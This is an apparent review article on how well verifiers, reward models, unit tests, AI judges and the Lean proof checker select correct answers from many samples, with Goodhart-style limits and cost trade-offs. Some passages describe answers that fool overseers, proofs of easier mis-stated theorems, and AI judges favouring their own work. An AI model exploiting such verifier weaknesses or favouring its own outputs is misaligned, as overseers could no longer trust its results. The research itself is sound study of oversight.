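A normal distribution thins out quickly. The forum post *When is Goodhart catastrophic* points out that fewer than 1% of values at least four standard deviations above the mean are also at least five above it. One enormous error is therefore much less likely than a moderate error on a good answer, so a very high score usually reflects both some error and some real quality.

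In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns, extreme values become rarer much more slowly. The most likely explanation for a very high score may then be a huge error on an ordinary answer. Suppose a verifier judges 999 answers in 1,000 perfectly but gives the remaining one a huge bonus, unrelated to its quality. The bonuses vary so much in size that any answer with a bonus outscores all those without, and the answer with the largest bonus always wins. Selection therefore works only if none of the N answers has a bonus, so the winner's expected quality is 0.999^N × m(N). The table gives quality in standard deviations above an average answer.

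| Samples | Normal errors, r = 0.5 | Perfect except for 1 answer in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 1.9 | 0.0 |

With up to 100 samples, the second verifier looks far better. With 10,000, about ten answers get a bonus, and the one the verifier chooses is on average no better than an answer drawn at random. This happens only because the bonuses vary in size. If they were all equal, the verifier would choose the best of the answers with a bonus, and quality would start rising again as the number of those answers grew.

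*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes a system that accepts only answers scoring above a threshold. It proves that if the verifier's errors are independent of quality and heavy-tailed, with a sufficiently heavier tail than quality has, the average quality of accepted answers falls back to the average for all answers as the threshold rises. If the tail of the errors thins out faster than any exponential curve, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of accepted answers instead rises without limit. Neither condition depends on the verifier's average error. Heavy-tailed errors can be harmless if quality has an even heavier tail, because the most extreme scores then belong to answers of exceptional quality.

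Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, which are models trained to score answers as people would. In one test, they scored 16,000 texts written by a language model and found an approximately normal distribution. They also searched for inputs with extremely high scores, but found none high enough to suggest a heavy tail. These results suggest, but don't prove, that the reward models' errors are not heavy-tailed. Experiments with other reward models have still found that answer quality falls under strong selection. Kwa and colleagues attribute this to errors that depend on quality.

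### Errors that depend on the answer

The assumption that errors are independent of quality is the weakest part of this theory. A commenter on the forum post objects that an expert who can normally judge a research proposal may fail completely if the proposal contains "superhumanly clever manipulation", and that such failures are not random noise. With independent errors, hard selection on heavy-tailed scores wastes the samples, but the result is no worse than a random answer. If the answers that fool the overseer also tend to be bad, selection can do worse than a random answer.

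Normal errors can also put a ceiling on selection if they depend on the answer's quality. Suppose quality follows a standard normal distribution and the verifier makes normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. If the errors are independent of quality, selection has no ceiling. But if the verifier makes these errors only on answers within one standard deviation of the average and judges all others perfectly, selection has a ceiling, even though the verifier is more accurate overall.

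An ordinary answer can score 8 with an error of about 7, which happens roughly one time in 4,000. An excellent answer can score 8 only if it is eight standard deviations above average, which happens less than one time in a quadrillion. The highest scores therefore almost all belong to ordinary answers. Kwa and colleagues say the expected quality approaches zero, but the arithmetic gives a limit of one standard deviation, because the best ordinary answers need the smallest errors to reach a high score. Either way, a verifier that scores excellent work perfectly still ends up selecting ordinary work, because it sometimes overrates it so badly.

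Checking a random selection of answers would not reliably reveal such problems. A verifier that makes one enormous error per million answers would most likely make none in a sample of 16,000. To measure how well it picks the best of 1,000 answers, an experimenter has to have it pick many times, from new answers each time, and compare the winners with ground truth. A hundred trials would take 100,000 answers, but the experimenter would need to check only the hundred winners.

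## Where does sampling stop helping language models?

Experiments with language models have produced every kind of curve the theory allows. With more samples, the success rate levels off when a vote or a reward model is used to pick the answer, but it has kept rising when strict tests are used instead. In one early experiment, it rose for the first 400 samples and then fell.

### Too many solutions to choose from

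Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) ran that experiment in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They collected 8,500 grade-school word problems, which they named GSM8K, and used 7,500 of them to train a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters. This generator wrote 100 solutions to each training problem. Cobbe and colleagues marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone, and trained a second model of the same size to predict the marks. They used this verifier for best-of-N sampling on new problems.

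With 100 solutions per problem, the generator and verifier together slightly outperformed a single answer from a model with 175 billion parameters. Sampling with a trained verifier therefore improved performance about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size. The success rate rose up to 400 solutions and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger search eventually finds wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly.

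The decline means that, on at least some problems, the solutions the verifier scored highest were less reliable than those just below them. Cobbe and colleagues got better results by taking a vote among several of the top-ranked solutions to choose the final answer. This probably works because a wrong solution with an unusually high score rarely has the same answer as the others. Voting worked best with the top three to five of 100 solutions, and with about the top 30 of 3,200.

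How many candidates a verifier can use well depends on how it was trained. *V-STaR* (2024) compares two verifiers trained on the same data. The one trained to grade solutions individually stopped making good use of extra candidates after four on GSM8K. The one trained by comparing right solutions with wrong ones stayed far ahead of a majority vote up to 64 candidates, after which its lead began to shrink slightly.

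Cobbe and colleagues also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, which looks encouraging for weak overseers. They suspect that the verifier often relied on fairly crude signs of a good solution instead of checking the reasoning. But even the small verifier had learned from about 750,000 solutions marked against known answers. Someone overseeing a system more capable than themselves would have few such solutions to learn from.

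### Votes and reward models

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) drew far more samples. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote 10,000 solutions to each of 128 MATH benchmark problems, and the paper compared three ways of choosing an answer: taking the most common one, taking the one a reward model scored highest, and holding a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. All three levelled off at around 100 samples. The table shows the method that gained most after that.

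| Samples per problem | Coverage | Success of the method that gained most |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.9% | 40.5% |
| 10,000 | 98.4% | 41.4% |

With a hundred times as many samples, about 20 more of the 128 problems had at least one correct sample, but the selection method picked a correct solution for about one more problem.

A vote levels off because it converges on the model's most common answer to each problem. Its ceiling is therefore the share of problems on which that answer is right, which is near 43% in Iyengar's analysis of the same 10,000 samples. Rare correct solutions to the other problems don't raise this ceiling, even if there are many of them in total.

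Average accuracy can also level off while voting lowers accuracy on some problems. Suppose the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%. A single sample is right 40% of the time, a vote among three is right 35% of the time, and a vote among thousands is almost never right. Depending on the mix of easy and hard questions, average accuracy can rise and then fall as more samples are added.

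A reward model doesn't have this limitation, because it can select a single correct solution by giving it the top score. Brown and colleagues checked whether the language model had reached correct answers by chance through nonsensical reasoning, which would have left a reward model nothing to recognise. They read 105 solutions with correct final answers to GSM8K problems and found sound reasoning in more than 90% of them. On problems that the model solved less than 10% of the time, 11 of 15 solutions were sound and one was not. The other three belonged to a problem whose official answer was wrong. So, at least on GSM8K, a better verifier would have had sound reasoning to detect.

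This may not be true of much weaker generators. Pythia-160M solved 0.27% of the MATH problems with one sample, but its coverage reached 57% with 10,000 samples. Many of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses. If so, coverage overstates the share of problems for which even a perfect judge of the reasoning could select a sound solution.

AI judges also accept too many wrong answers. Iyengar examined eight judges' verdicts on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to 500 competition problems. A judge picked at random accepted 93% of the correct answers and 51% of the wrong ones, so its approval multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by only 1.8.

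### Wrong programs that pass the tests

With programming problems, a verifier can run each candidate program against tests, but the tests may miss mistakes. One problem in the HumanEval benchmark asks for a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a program that also rounded them down to whole numbers, and it passed because the tests contained only whole numbers.

Stroebl and colleagues measured how often this happens. They used the original tests of HumanEval and a similar benchmark, MBPP, as the verifier, and much larger sets of hidden tests as ground truth. They collected at least 200 programs per model for each HumanEval problem and 50 for each MBPP problem. For one weak model that often failed to produce any passing program, they collected 1,000 per HumanEval problem.

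Among programs that passed the tests, the share that were correct rose with the model's single-attempt success rate. The relationship was close to linear across several model families. Even with repeated sampling, many of the weaker models could not reach GPT-4o's single-attempt success rate. Coding problems with poor tests accounted for most of the effect.

Stroebl and colleagues also estimated how Llama 3.1 8B performs on HumanEval. In their simplified model, 58% of the problems are easy. Llama's programs are correct 87% of the time on the easy problems and 13% of the time on the rest, and the tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. We can use these figures to calculate the results on 100 problems if Llama keeps writing programs until one passes.

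| Attempt | Correct program passes | Wrong program passes | Still no passing program |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 56 | 11 | 33 |
| Second | 8 | 6 | 18 |
| Third | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| All later attempts | 4 | 7 | 0 |

Success rises from 56% to a ceiling of 72%. But from the third attempt on, the tests pass more wrong programs than correct ones, because nearly all the remaining problems are hard. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, stopping after two attempts is best. In Stroebl's measurements on four models, the best number of attempts was never more than five when a wrong program counted four times as much as a correct one.

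The passing programs that turned out to be wrong also broke the prompt's naming and commenting rules more often than correct programs did.

A verifier's error rate can also change with the generator. Iyengar found that reward models with a fixed passing score let through a larger share of a stronger model's mistakes, as the HumanEval tests did. Of 19 reward models, 16 passed wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct more often than wrong answers from its smaller version. When Iyengar reset the passing score for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only nine of the 19 did so, about as many as expected by chance. The problem was therefore mostly that the passing score was too low for the stronger model, which is easy to correct with a sample of its correct answers. A fixed set of unit tests can't be corrected this way because it has no passing score to adjust.

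### Stricter tests

Success can keep rising for much longer if the tests rarely pass a wrong program. CodeContests is a set of competition problems, each with some public tests and a larger hidden set. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs through both sets of tests and used the public ones as the verifier. On most problems, the public tests passed no wrong programs. A sample from Llama-3-8B-Instruct uses one unit of budget, and a sample from a larger model uses more.

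| Budget per problem | Success |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2.9% |
| 16 | 7.1% |
| 64 | 11.0% |
| 256 | 15.3% |

Each fourfold increase in budget added about four percentage points, with no sign of levelling off. Part of the rise may come from better generators rather than more samples, because the system could choose its mix of models and the smallest budget did not cover a single sample from the largest model.

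In the best-known result of this kind, from Brown and colleagues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the software issues in a benchmark called SWE-bench Lite with one attempt per issue, and 56% with 250. The best system of the time fixed 43% with one attempt. Five attempts per issue by DeepSeek fixed 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue by GPT-4o fixed 24% for $39.

But the 56% is coverage. The same tests picked the winning attempt and defined success, so the selection could not go wrong. A programmer fixing a new bug doesn't usually have a finished set of tests for the repair.

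These tests have faults. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite issues had tests that gave different results on the same code from one run to the next. In CodeContests, 35 of 122 problems had solutions that were listed as correct but failed the tests. When tests reject correct programs, the main effect is that more samples are needed. Inconsistent results are more serious, because a wrong program that fails once may pass on a later run.

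### Coding agents

Sampling a coding agent takes a lot of compute because each attempt involves reading files, editing them and running commands, so the data are limited. Iyengar found no public collection with more than about 25 graded attempts per issue by the same agent, and could test selection from at most 16 attempts.

The experiment used 492 issues from SWE-Bench Verified, a human-checked version of the benchmark. A language model acted as the verifier, estimating how likely each repair was to be correct. A single attempt fixed 32.5% of the issues. Submitting that attempt only if the verifier rated it at least 50% likely to be correct lowered this to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some good repairs and there was no second attempt to submit instead. A verifier like this helps only when there are several attempts to choose from. With two or more, submitting the highest-scoring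 repair did better than any fixed threshold Iyengar tried.

Sixteen attempts are too few to tell where an agent's success levels off. Iyengar extended the measurement for coverage only, by treating 175 different systems as 175 attempts at the same 500 issues. All 175 systems failed on the same 26 issues, so even a perfect verifier choosing among their repairs could get at most 94.8% of the issues fixed.

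Most measurements so far come from models that are now old, such as Llama 3 and GPT-4o. Newer models level off for the same reasons, but the older models' plateaus are a poor guide to the level a 2026 model would reach. When Iyengar tried to predict coverage for the 175 systems from a few of the oldest ones, every method's predictions were far too low because later systems were much stronger.

### A proof checker and 4,000 problems

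A proof checker comes closest to a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer. The leading one in mathematics is Lean, a programming language in which people or AI systems can write theorems and proofs. Lean's small core program, the kernel, checks whether each proof follows from the rules of logic. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes Lean as a response to a "trust bottleneck", since no mathematician can personally check every result.

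The kernel could itself contain a bug that lets a false proof through, and Lean has had at least one such bug. Users can guard against this by exporting a proof and having an independent program check it again, as Lean's chief architect points out in *Lean* (de Moura, 2026).

Lean makes many samples useful. Brown and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 130 mathematics problems already stated in Lean. With enough attempts, Llama proved more of them than the much stronger GPT-4o did in a single attempt.

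In October 2026, OpenAI gave proof checking a much harder test by posting 722 manuscripts with results on 372 open mathematics problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. About 9% of them therefore led to a published result. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. It very roughly estimates the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result.

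*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) notes that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, so OpenAI's release can't show how success changes with the number of samples. The release is still evidence of what a proof checker can do when a model writes mathematics faster than people can read it.

The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of these three did, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean.

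This is weak evidence that proof checking works, because all three withdrawals go back to one error, and an error in a randomly chosen manuscript would have had a 55% chance of falling in one without Lean code anyway. The checker's design is a better reason for confidence, since the kernel would have rejected a proof that depended on the wrong sign, however convincing it looked to a reader.

### Does the formal statement say what was meant?

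The kernel guarantees only that the proof establishes the statement in the file, so someone still has to judge whether that statement matches the theorem in the paper. Xena illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. An obvious Lean version, stated for all natural numbers a, b and c, is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

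That mistake is harmless because the kernel will reject every attempted proof of a false statement. The dangerous mistakes produce a statement that is true but easier to prove than the intended one. The kernel then correctly accepts a proof of the wrong theorem, and noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* warns that no error message will reveal it. More sampling doesn't help, because it makes the system more likely to prove the easier statement. So even with a perfect proof checker, the system can solve at most the share of problems that have a faithful formal statement.

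Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's release, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that 42% of the results had a complete Lean certificate, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, many of the papers still lacked this confirmation, although Xena saw no reason to expect failures.

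The risk is greater when the same system writes both the statement and the proof. The company Axiom's system works this way, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). It translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and then looks for a proof, while a separate program checks every step. If the translation is wrong, the proof can match it and pass every check without solving the original problem.

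A simple search can also find two kinds of shortcut in Lean proofs. A placeholder called "sorry" makes Lean accept a claim without proof, and Lean then accepts everything that depends on that claim. Other commands hand part of the checking to the compiler, so readers must trust much more code than the kernel. noze checked the main files for ten results and found neither kind.

Even with these gaps, a proof checker greatly reduces what an overseer has to judge. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean is 13 million lines long, which nobody could check by reading. The statement of the theorem is two lines long, and any mathematician who knows Lean can spot the problem with zero. A computer can check the proof, though it has to be a large one. Xena reports that the check first ran out of memory and succeeded only after Anthropic provided a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes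 of memory.

Some statements are longer. A proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines just to state the question, because Lean's main library, which experts check by hand, lacks some of the concepts. The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Axiom's proof of it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-written library. Those definitions determine what is on the list, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

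In Xena's view, the fact that Axiom's system proved the statement is by far the best evidence that the statement is right. This reasoning works for some mistakes. If the definition of one group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list, making the theorem false and impossible to prove. But a definition that let in too much would leave the theorem true and easier to prove, and only someone who read the definitions would notice.

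## Does spending compute on checking raise the limit?

Spending compute on more accurate checking, instead of on more candidates, can raise the limit because the limit depends on how often the verifier errs. The size of the increase depends mainly on whether a second check repeats the first one's mistakes.

### Asking the same judge again

The simplest method is to ask a judge about each answer several times and accept the answer if most of the verdicts are favourable. Suppose, as before, that a generator is right one time in five and that a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, which gives a ceiling of 69%. If every verdict errs independently, a majority of three accepts a wrong answer with probability

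3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

and the ceiling rises to 90%. If the judge makes the same mistakes every time, repetition changes nothing. The middle case in the table is a judge that makes half of its errors every time and the other half at random.

| Verdicts per answer | Independent errors | Half the errors repeat | All errors repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| 3 | 90% | 80% | 69% |
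| 9 | 99.6% | 83% | 69% |
| No limit | 100% | 83% | 69% |

Repeating the check can also lower the limit. Iyengar models this by giving each answer its own probability of acceptance. With enough votes, the majority accepts every answer with a probability above one half and rejects every answer with a probability below it. A wrong answer that the judge would accept in three checks out of four is therefore always accepted.

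In Iyengar's example, the generator is right 40% of the time. The judge always accepts 90% of the correct answers and always rejects the other 10%. Of the wrong answers, 60% are persuasive, and each call accepts them with probability 0.75. Each call accepts the remaining 40% with probability 0.05. A single call therefore accepts 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 47% of the wrong answers, and the ceiling is

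(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.47) = 56%.

With very many calls, majority voting accepts every persuasive wrong answer and no other wrong answers, so the false acceptance rate rises to 60%. The true acceptance rate stays at 90%, and the ceiling falls to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.36) = 50%. Nine calls already lower it to 51%.

More votes lower the ceiling when they multiply false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. In the example, the factors are 1.28 for false acceptances and 1 for true ones. If each call instead accepted each correct answer with probability 0.6, voting would raise the true acceptance rate from 60% to 100%, a factor of 1.67, and the ceiling would rise from 46% to 53% despite the additional false acceptances.

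Iyengar tested which case applies to real judges, using the eight AI judges described earlier. Each call returned the verdict of one randomly chosen judge. On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Taking a majority of nine calls instead of one multiplied false acceptances by 1.052 and true acceptances by 1.026, which met the condition for harm.

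However, the harm was slight. The ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, but the average ceiling stayed at 72%. Success changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points, so the extra calls were mostly a waste of money. They helped on GPQA's science questions, because false acceptances fell by a quarter while true acceptances rose by 7%. Nine calls raised success by 1.2 points with four candidates per question and by 4.8 points with 64.

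Even that gain, measured with 64 candidates, was only about half the 10 points forecast from the judges' average error rates. The forecast was too high because the judges' accuracy varied with the difficulty of the question.

### Verifiers that reason first

A judge that is usually wrong about a case needs a better way of judging rather than more votes. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, tested several models on pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, so guessing would be right half the time. The pairs were hard to judge because the researchers had picked them by hand from cases left over from their experiments with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

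| Judge | One verdict | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, reasoning version | 80% | 89% |
| o1-preview, a reasoning model | 85% | 92% |

Voting made GPT-4o worse and the two reasoning models better. Five votes would have made o1-preview right 97% of the time if its errors had been independent and equally likely on every pair. It did worse than that, so it must have repeated some errors in most of its verdicts. The difference between the two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash is larger than any gain from voting. These models are all old now, but the comparison suggests that reasoning before the verdict removes errors that repeated voting does not.

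A reasoning verifier checks a solution step by step in writing and ends with a yes or no. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, use the probability the model gives to "yes" as the score and average it over up to 32 separate checks. The simplest version only prompts an ordinary model to do this. In a better version, GPT-4o writes sample checks after being given the correct answer, and the researchers discard those with the wrong verdict and train a smaller model on the rest. The trained verifier needed much less compute than the prompted one to reach the same success rate. But its training relied on a stronger model and known answers, and someone overseeing the most capable system available may have neither.

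The way a solution is written also affects how well a model can check it. Zhao and colleagues had the verifier first rewrite each solution as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, then look for errors. On problems from AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics competition, this verifier misjudged 7% of both the correct and the wrong solutions. Without the rewriting, it misjudged 11% of the correct solutions and 12% of the wrong ones. The test covered only six AIME problems, and the improvement on the easier MATH benchmark was just one or two points. Splitting a solution into pieces and checking each in a separate conversation made the verifier less accurate than checking the whole solution at once.

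A verifier that looks for flaws may report flaws that aren't there. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a system for mathematical proofs that adds a second check, called meta-verification, to test whether the reported flaws are real. This greatly reduced the number of false reports. The developers also spent more compute checking proofs that were hard to judge, then trained the verifier on the resulting verdicts, without human labels. If those verdicts are mostly right, the extra compute improves later verdicts as well as the current ones.

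### Comparing candidates with one another

Zhao and colleagues combined repeated checks with direct comparisons. For each question, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 solutions and checked each one 50 times, answering yes or no. A solution's score was its share of yes answers. If the three best solutions scored within five percentage points of each other and disagreed on the final answer, the model compared them in pairs. In each comparison, it looked for where the two solutions diverged and judged which was right at those points. It repeated each comparison 100 times, and the solution that won the most pairings became the answer.

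The scores can identify a correct answer that a vote among the solutions would miss. On one AIME problem, 124 of the 200 solutions answered 1, which was wrong, and only one gave the correct answer, 601. The correct solution scored 98%, while none of those that answered 1 scored above 36%.

The problem also shows why averaging the verdicts can be better than taking a majority. A wrong solution with the answer 6 scored 76%, and another with the answer 0 scored 52%. A majority of the 50 verdicts would have accepted all three solutions, and choosing among them at random would have been right at most one time in three. Fifty checks measure a judge's opinion precisely enough to separate 98% from 76%, though they don't correct it.

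The comparisons matter more when the scores are nearly equal. On MATH, the three best solutions to a problem had an average score of almost 90%, so the scores barely separated them. Without comparisons, the method solved 457 of the 500 problems, slightly fewer than the 460 that a vote among the solutions got right. With comparisons, it solved 467. A disagreement between two solutions gives the verifier a specific place to check, and models are much better at judging a suspected error than at finding one. Debate between AI systems relies on the same advantage.

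More candidates also seemed to make the verifier more accurate. Zhao and colleagues looked only at questions with at least one correct solution among the candidates, leaving out the easiest questions. The verifier succeeded more often on these questions as the number of candidates grew, even though a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that might fool it. They suggest that a larger pool is more likely to include a correct solution that is written rigorously and easy to check.

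This qualifies the earlier objection that the thousandth answer is no easier to judge than the first. Answers don't get easier to judge on average, but a larger sample may include a correct answer that is clearer than the rest. That helps only if the verifier scores clear, correct work above persuasive mistakes. Zhao and colleagues tested no more than 200 candidates, so their results don't show what happens with a thousand.

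### Combining different verifiers

Different verifiers are less likely to share errors than repeated calls to the same one. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) combined 33 reward models and AI judges to produce the Weaver scores that Iyengar tested. Simply averaging verifiers did slightly worse than submitting the first answer. With 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B, an average of ten highly ranked reward models picked a correct answer to 41.3% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a selection of hard GPQA questions, compared with 42.9% for the first answer.

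Weaver gives more weight to more accurate verifiers. It converts every score to a yes or no, discards verifiers that seem uninformative, and estimates the accuracy of the rest from how often they agree. It needs only a small sample of answers marked right or wrong, which it uses to estimate how often answers are correct.

A simplified case with three judges shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose they are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, equally often on correct and wrong answers, and err independently. The first two agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. The first and third agree 66% of the time, and the second and third 62%. For any two judges with accuracies x and y,

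2 × agreement − 1 = (2x − 1)(2y − 1).

The three pairs give 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For the first judge, 2x − 1 is therefore √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8, so x is 90%. Someone can work this out without seeing any correct answers, as long as the judges are right more often than not.

The method fails if judges share their errors. Suppose the second judge is an exact copy of the third, so both are right 70% of the time and always agree. The first judge agrees with each of them 66% of the time. The same calculation rates the two copies as 100% accurate and the first judge, the most accurate of the three, as 66% accurate. Weaver's basic model also assumes that judges err independently, so it could give a group of similar judges far too much weight.

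In practice, Weaver did very well in its developers' tests. The table gives its results with 100 answers per question.

| Method | GPQA Diamond | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Vote among the answers | 47.4% | 72.2% |
| Average of ten reward models | 41.3% | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 72.1% | 87.7% |
| Perfect verifier | 81.0% | 91.9% |

On average, Weaver closed about four-fifths of the gap between a vote and a perfect verifier. It kept improving up to about a thousand answers per question, while other methods levelled off much earlier. Adding more verifiers helped less and less, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute to biases the verifiers share on hard questions. Asking each verifier several times, with different prompts or more randomness, helped only modestly.

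The GPQA result is hard to reconcile with that of Iyengar, who picked answers by Weaver's published scores and got about 43% right. Iyengar used an older Llama model and a larger set of GPQA questions, which may explain part of the difference. Another possible reason is that Saad-Falcon and colleagues explored fitting Weaver separately to easy and hard questions, sorted by the share of answers that were correct, which an overseer would not know. The average over four benchmarks is therefore better evidence for weighting than the 25-point gain on GPQA Diamond.

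### The same budget for solving and checking

Most of these comparisons hold the number of candidates fixed, which makes checking look cheaper than it is. Singhi and colleagues measured the full cost. If one solution costs one unit and each check costs λ units, then S solutions with V checks each cost

S × (1 + λV).

The trained verifier wrote checks up to twice as long as a solution, so λ was 2. One solution with 32 checks therefore used 65 units of compute, enough to generate 65 solutions and vote among them.

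With the same number of solutions, the verifier clearly beat voting, and it matched voting with only a quarter as many. But with the checks included, it needed eight times as much compute as voting to reach the same success rate. It needed 128 times as much compute to beat voting's best result by 3.8%, which is at most about five of the 128 MATH problems in the test. The gains were larger on the hardest problems, where the verifier solved up to 30% more than voting did.

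Voting levelled off at around 128 solutions. With a smaller compute budget, generating more solutions was the better use of it. With a larger one, further solutions did not improve the vote, so even checks that used a lot of compute were worthwhile. The best division also changed as the budget grew. Iyengar reports that Singhi and colleagues found that the number of solutions should grow as the budget to the power 0.57, and the number of checks per solution as the budget to the power 0.39. A hundred times the budget would then allow about 14 times as many solutions, with six times as many checks of each.

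Iyengar tested this rule and two simpler ones with the eight AI judges, counting each verdict as using as much compute as an answer. The figures show how far each rule fell short of the best choice in hindsight, averaged over a range of compute budgets.

| Rule | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Always one verdict per answer | 0.1 points | 2.6 points |
| Always nine verdicts per answer | 1.7 points | 3.8 points |
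| Singhi and colleagues' rule | 0.05 points | 1.2 points |

Using nine verdicts per answer gave the worst results on both benchmarks, even on GPQA, where nine verdicts improve the choice among a fixed set of candidates. When the budget is small, collecting that many verdicts leaves too little of it to produce a correct candidate.

At full strength, Zhao and colleagues' method cost about $650 per question at the prices of the time. It checks each of 200 solutions 50 times, and each of those 10,000 checks uses about 13,000 tokens (word fragments). Discarding weak candidates after ten checks reduced the cost to $200. Having the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash do the checking reduced it to $12 and brought the total compute to roughly that of a vote among 500 solutions by Gemini 1.5 Pro. The table compares both versions with votes among 200 and 1,000 solutions. Pro wrote all the solutions.

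| Benchmark | One solution | Vote among 200 | Vote among 1,000 | 200, checked by Pro | 200, checked by Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (15 questions) | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 460 | 467 | 456 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 120 | 135 | 119 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 73 | 97 | 84 |

Flash's checks were more accurate than the vote among 1,000 solutions on AIME and LiveBench Reasoning, with about half the compute, and slightly less accurate on the other two benchmarks. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of a few questions mean little. Voting among more solutions would not have closed the gap on AIME, where a vote among 10,000 was no more accurate than a vote among 50.

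This is encouraging for oversight because a cheaper model improved the choice among a more expensive model's answers. But Flash was about as good as Pro at solving these problems, scoring 407 to Pro's 426 on MATH and 65 to Pro's 63 on LiveBench Reasoning. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about an overseer who could not solve most of the problems alone.

Training can greatly reduce the compute needed for checking. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a small model, with 400 million parameters, to predict Weaver's combined verdicts. On GPQA Diamond, it kept about 98% of Weaver's performance and beat voting by about 23 points, while adding only 0.57% to the compute used to generate the answers. That figure excludes the compute for running all 33 verifiers to produce the training data, and the small model works only for the kind of task it was trained on. Still, someone who has to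 judge many similar answers can get good verdicts with little more compute than voting requires.

### Judges that resemble the generator

Singhi and colleagues used the same model, or a fine-tuned copy of it, to write and check solutions, as did Zhao and colleagues in their main experiment. A model that produces a flawed argument may also accept it when checking. Research on self-preference, the tendency of AI judges to favour their own model's work, gives some idea of how large this problem might be.

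A judge that prefers its own answers is not necessarily biased. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model judging its own answers against a much weaker model's may be right to choose its own every time, and that many early studies did not separate this from bias. A preference for AI work in general can also be justified. In *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, Dolan (2026) reports that an AI judge preferred AI-written reviews of research papers to those by well-paid human experts in a large majority of cases, and so did former journal editors.

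In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions, and each then ranked all eight answers. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges placed it. All eight favoured their own answers, including the two whose answers the panel ranked last. Answer quality cannot explain this difference unless each judge detected merits in its own answer that the other seven missed.

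More capable judges may not be fairer. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026). Using a different model from the same developer as the judge may not solve the problem either. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that work with both images and text. In 9 of 12 pairings of different Qwen models, the judge favoured the other Qwen model.

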